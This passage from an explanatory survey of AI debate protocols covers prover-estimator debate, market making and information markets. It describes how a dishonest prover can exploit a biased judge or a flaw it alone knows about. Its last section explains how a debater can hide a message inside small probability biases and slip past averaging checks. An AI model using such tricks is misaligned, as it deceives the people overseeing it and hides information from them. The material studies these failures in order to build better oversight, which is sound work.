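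The July 2026 version, which has three additional authors, corrects an error in the original. Its payoff rule also differs from the one in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, where Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the protocol. In the announcement, the rewards grew by a factor the trainer chose, and the judge checked in every round whether the estimates were consistent. In the revised version, the growth factor is ρ, and a random draw replaces the judge in every round but the last.

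### Doubts about the protocol

Barnes praised the technical work in a comment on the announcement but said it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. A protocol can always be safe by distrusting every argument that might be obfuscated. She thought the hard part was recognising the honest arguments that are long and fragile, and she didn't think the protocol solved her original examples.

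She also objected that the stability condition seemed to exclude any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof in which every step must be correct. The revised definition admits them, because an argument with q subclaims always has ρ of at most q. But when every step matters, ρ equals q, and the honest prover's guaranteed reward falls to 1/q^(d+1). Picking subclaims at random would find a single flaw with probability 1/q^d, so the protocol has no advantage over random picking for these arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical subclaims to a computer proof checker and using prover-estimator debate for the rest. Nobody knows how many real questions have stable arguments.

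Another commenter, Gurkenglas, asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. In the factoring example, a prover that had chosen the two primes could steer every round towards the range that contains the factor. After six rounds, the estimator would be 99.9999% sure that the last range was clear. The prover would say "too high", the judge would find the factor there, and the prover would earn almost 1, far more than an honest prover's guaranteed reward. The theorem avoids this by letting the estimator draw on the prover's strategy. Irving replied that the debaters should be copies of one model or similar models, and that the estimator should be able to see the prover's reasoning or context. He accepted that a much stronger prover could make arguments that the estimator couldn't defend against.

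Charlie Steiner raised the problem of a biased judge, such as one who finds any negatively worded claim improbable. A prover who writes the subclaims could word them so that the judge's opinions contradict each other. The estimator would then lose a bet either for disagreeing with the judge in the last round or for being inconsistent in an earlier one. Irving agreed that systematic bias can defeat the method, even before considering training.

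### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models as both prover and estimator, which they describe as the first complete test of the protocol. Both models started as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The questions were about long passages of text, and stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, stood in for the judge. Guan and Hou ran up to 100 rounds of training, updating the estimator every round but the prover only every fifth, because the theory assumes that the estimator responds to a fixed prover.

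The estimator didn't become reliably better calibrated. Its Brier loss fluctuated throughout, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely differed from the original model's. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate, the subclaims were barely related to the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly all of them about a 50% chance.

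Guan and Hou interpret this as a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models learn from gradient-based training, but their evidence doesn't establish that. The prover barely changed, so the experiment didn't test the incentives. They also acknowledge that the models were small, the debates were shallow and none of the tests measured obfuscation. Because they trained the estimator with a Brier score on labels for the subclaims, the experiment didn't test whether the prover's bets could make the estimator accurate. The result does show that small models lack the skill to split a question into sensible subclaims and didn't learn it from the reward.

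### Market making

Evan Hubinger's 2020 proposal, market making, uses one model, the predictor, to estimate probabilities and another, the adversary, to write arguments. The predictor states the probability that it expects a human judge to assign to a claim at the end. The adversary writes an argument meant to change that prediction, the predictor makes a new prediction, and they repeat this for several rounds. The judge then reads all the arguments and states a final probability. After training, the trainer keeps the predictor and discards the adversary.

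If the predictor's report in some round is r, its loss for that round is

−b ln r − (1 − b) ln(1 − r),

which is the log score weighted by the judge's final belief. The predictor does best to report the value of b that it expects. The adversary's reward is the absolute change in the prediction, so moving it from 30% to 80% earns 0.5. The proposal compares the prediction to a market price and the adversary to a trader who profits by moving it.

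Suppose a strong argument would move a judge from 30% to 80%. A predictor that initially predicts 30% has a loss of 1.03 for that round, while one that anticipates the argument and predicts 80% has a loss of 0.50 and leaves the adversary nothing to gain. If a good rebuttal would bring the judge back to 40%, the adversary could gain 0.4 by presenting that rebuttal against a prediction of 80%, so the predictor should predict 40% from the start. At the hoped-for equilibrium, no argument can move the prediction, and it equals what the judge would believe after hearing everything relevant.

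A stable prediction, like any forecast of a verdict, can still be wrong, because the judge may believe a false argument that no reply can undo. One critic imagined an adversary that persuades the judge to stop reading, which would also make the prediction stable.

Other critics doubted that the equilibrium exists. Suppose a coin has landed heads and both models can see it. The judge gives heads a 50% chance unless the adversary uses its only turn to reveal the coin. If the adversary always revealed it, the predictor would say 100% at once and the adversary would earn nothing. The adversary could then earn 0.5 by staying silent, because the judge would end at 50% and the predictor would have to follow. If the adversary reveals the coin half the time, the predictor does best to start at 75%. The prediction then moves by 0.25 whether or not the adversary reveals the coin, so neither model can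 do better by changing its strategy. The game therefore settles on an opening prediction of 75%, even though both models know the coin landed heads.

Hubinger responded to this kind of objection that the adversary should maximise only its reward for the current step, without considering how its habits affect the predictor's training. That isn't enough in the coin example, because when the predictor says 100%, the adversary earns more in that same step by staying silent. More turns might reduce the problem, since the predictor could expect the adversary to reveal the coin later. But an adversary that looked beyond the current step could also earn more by moving the prediction up, down and up again.

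Another objection is that market making requires more work from the judge than debate does. Suppose the question is the sum of 1,024 numbers, and the judge can add only two at a time. In a debate, each debater can state the sums of the two halves, and the judge has to follow only the half they disagree about. Repeating this narrows the dispute to a single number in ten steps. In market making, the judge has to work out the total from the arguments, which takes about 1,000 additions.

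Hubinger suggested letting the adversary cite the predictor's answers for the two halves of a sum. If those answers are right, the judge can add them in one step, and the same reasoning applies to each half. But the judge has to trust predictions it can't check, and for most questions it isn't clear what counts as a smaller part. Two wrong answers could also support each other, as when the predictor's "2 + 5 = 8" is used to justify "8 − 5 = 2" and vice versa.

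### Later versions of market making

In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) tried the procedure with GPT, Qwen and Llama models on five tests of factual knowledge, common sense and ethical judgement. They prompted the models without training them, and the same model played both roles. There was no separate judge, so the predictor gave its own opinion of the claim and revised it after each argument. The process stopped after ten opinions, or earlier if the last three were within 20 percentage points of each other.

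The Qwen models' final answers were on average 6 to 10 percentage points more accurate than their first answers, depending on the test. The GPT and Llama models gained 3 to 5 points on a test of common misconceptions, but their results on the other tests ranged from a 1-point loss to a 2-point gain. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models lost accuracy on four of the five tests. Because Gho and colleagues compared each final answer with the model's first one, some of the gains may come from giving the model another chance to think. The stopping rule is also loose, since opinions of 40%, 50% and 60% would count as an equilibrium even though they change the answer. The experiment provides little evidence about the proposed incentives because no model received a reward.

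*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) changes what the adversary earns, because paying for any change in belief rewards a misleading claim as much as a useful one. Copies of a model take turns adding information, each piece at a price, and the judge makes a decision after each one. At the end, the judge uses everything it has learned to estimate how much each piece improved its decision. Each copy receives that estimated improvement minus the price.

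In one of the paper's examples, the judge thinks an event is 10% likely. A true but misleading fact raises this to 40%, and further context lowers it to 20%. The judge's decision is a probability report, valued at its log score, with nothing deducted for information. If the judge valued each contribution immediately, revealing the fact alone would earn 0.31, while revealing it with the context would earn only 0.04. Under the new rule, a copy that reveals the fact alone loses 0.05 once another copy adds the context, and the second copy earns 0.09, so the first copy does better to include the context itself.

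Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that, at equilibrium, the first copy gives the most valuable information that no later copy can profitably add to, and the rest stay silent. The rewards don't sum to zero, so a fixed group of copies might collude to raise their total. The rule therefore lets new copies join until none expects to gain.

The equilibrium can still leave the judge with the wrong answer. In another of their examples, a piece of information that takes few resources to provide would correct a mistake worth 1 to the judge. A misleading reply that also takes few resources would undo the correction, and answering that reply would take resources worth 100. No copy would use that much to defend a gain of 1, so the correct information never appears. Prover-estimator debate has a similar limit, because an honest prover can lose if the only correct argument is too fragile to defend.

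### Passing on hidden information

Even debaters whose probabilities are nearly exact can use a debate for another purpose. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater could prove that it is, but choose evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The verdict would be correct, but the debater would have used the debate to tell the judge something nobody asked about.

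In doubly-efficient debate with cross-examination, one debater goes through a long computation with random steps and reports the probability that each step produces a 1. A random draw with that probability then determines the step's result. The opponent can stop the debate and challenge a report, and the judge checks it by sampling the step many times. Sampling is imprecise, so the judge has to tolerate small errors. In the least sensitive computations that Holland and colleagues consider, the judge rejects a report if it differs from the sampled frequency by 1/600 or more.

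A debater can hide a yes-or-no message within that tolerance by adding Δ to every report for "yes" and subtracting it for "no". Each step comes out as 1 slightly more or less often than it should, and someone who reads enough steps can recover the message. Holland and colleagues prove that if Δ is below 1/2,400, the debater's chance of winning against an honest opponent stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the chance that the computation gives the answer it is defending. The leaked information grows at least in proportion to Δ² times the number of steps, until the whole message has leaked. With Δ near 1/2,400, leaking the message takes on the order of millions of steps, so the result matters most for very long debates or for transcripts that people collect and reuse. A proper scoring rule would hardly discourage it, since the expected Brier penalty for each report would be Δ², or less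 than two ten-millionths.

Their partial remedy lets the opponent challenge the average error over a window of recent steps as well as the error in a single report. Averaging tends to cancel random errors but not a constant bias. In the same example, the opponent can detect a bias of 1/2,400 with a window of 256 steps and a bias of 1/15,000 with a window of 10,000. An honest debater defending a correct answer still wins at least 60% of the time, while a debater with a detectable bias wins less than 1% of the time. The judge has to check more as the window grows.

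Holland and colleagues say that this limits the strategy they studied but does not keep transcripts free of hidden information. For example, a debater that raised one reported probability and lowered the next would have an average error close to zero, and a reader who knew the pattern could still recover the message. Checking probabilities also does not stop a debater from hiding information in its choice between true pieces of evidence, as in the bridge example. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list a version of this as an open problem for prover-estimator debate, where the prover could hide information in the subclaims it chooses.
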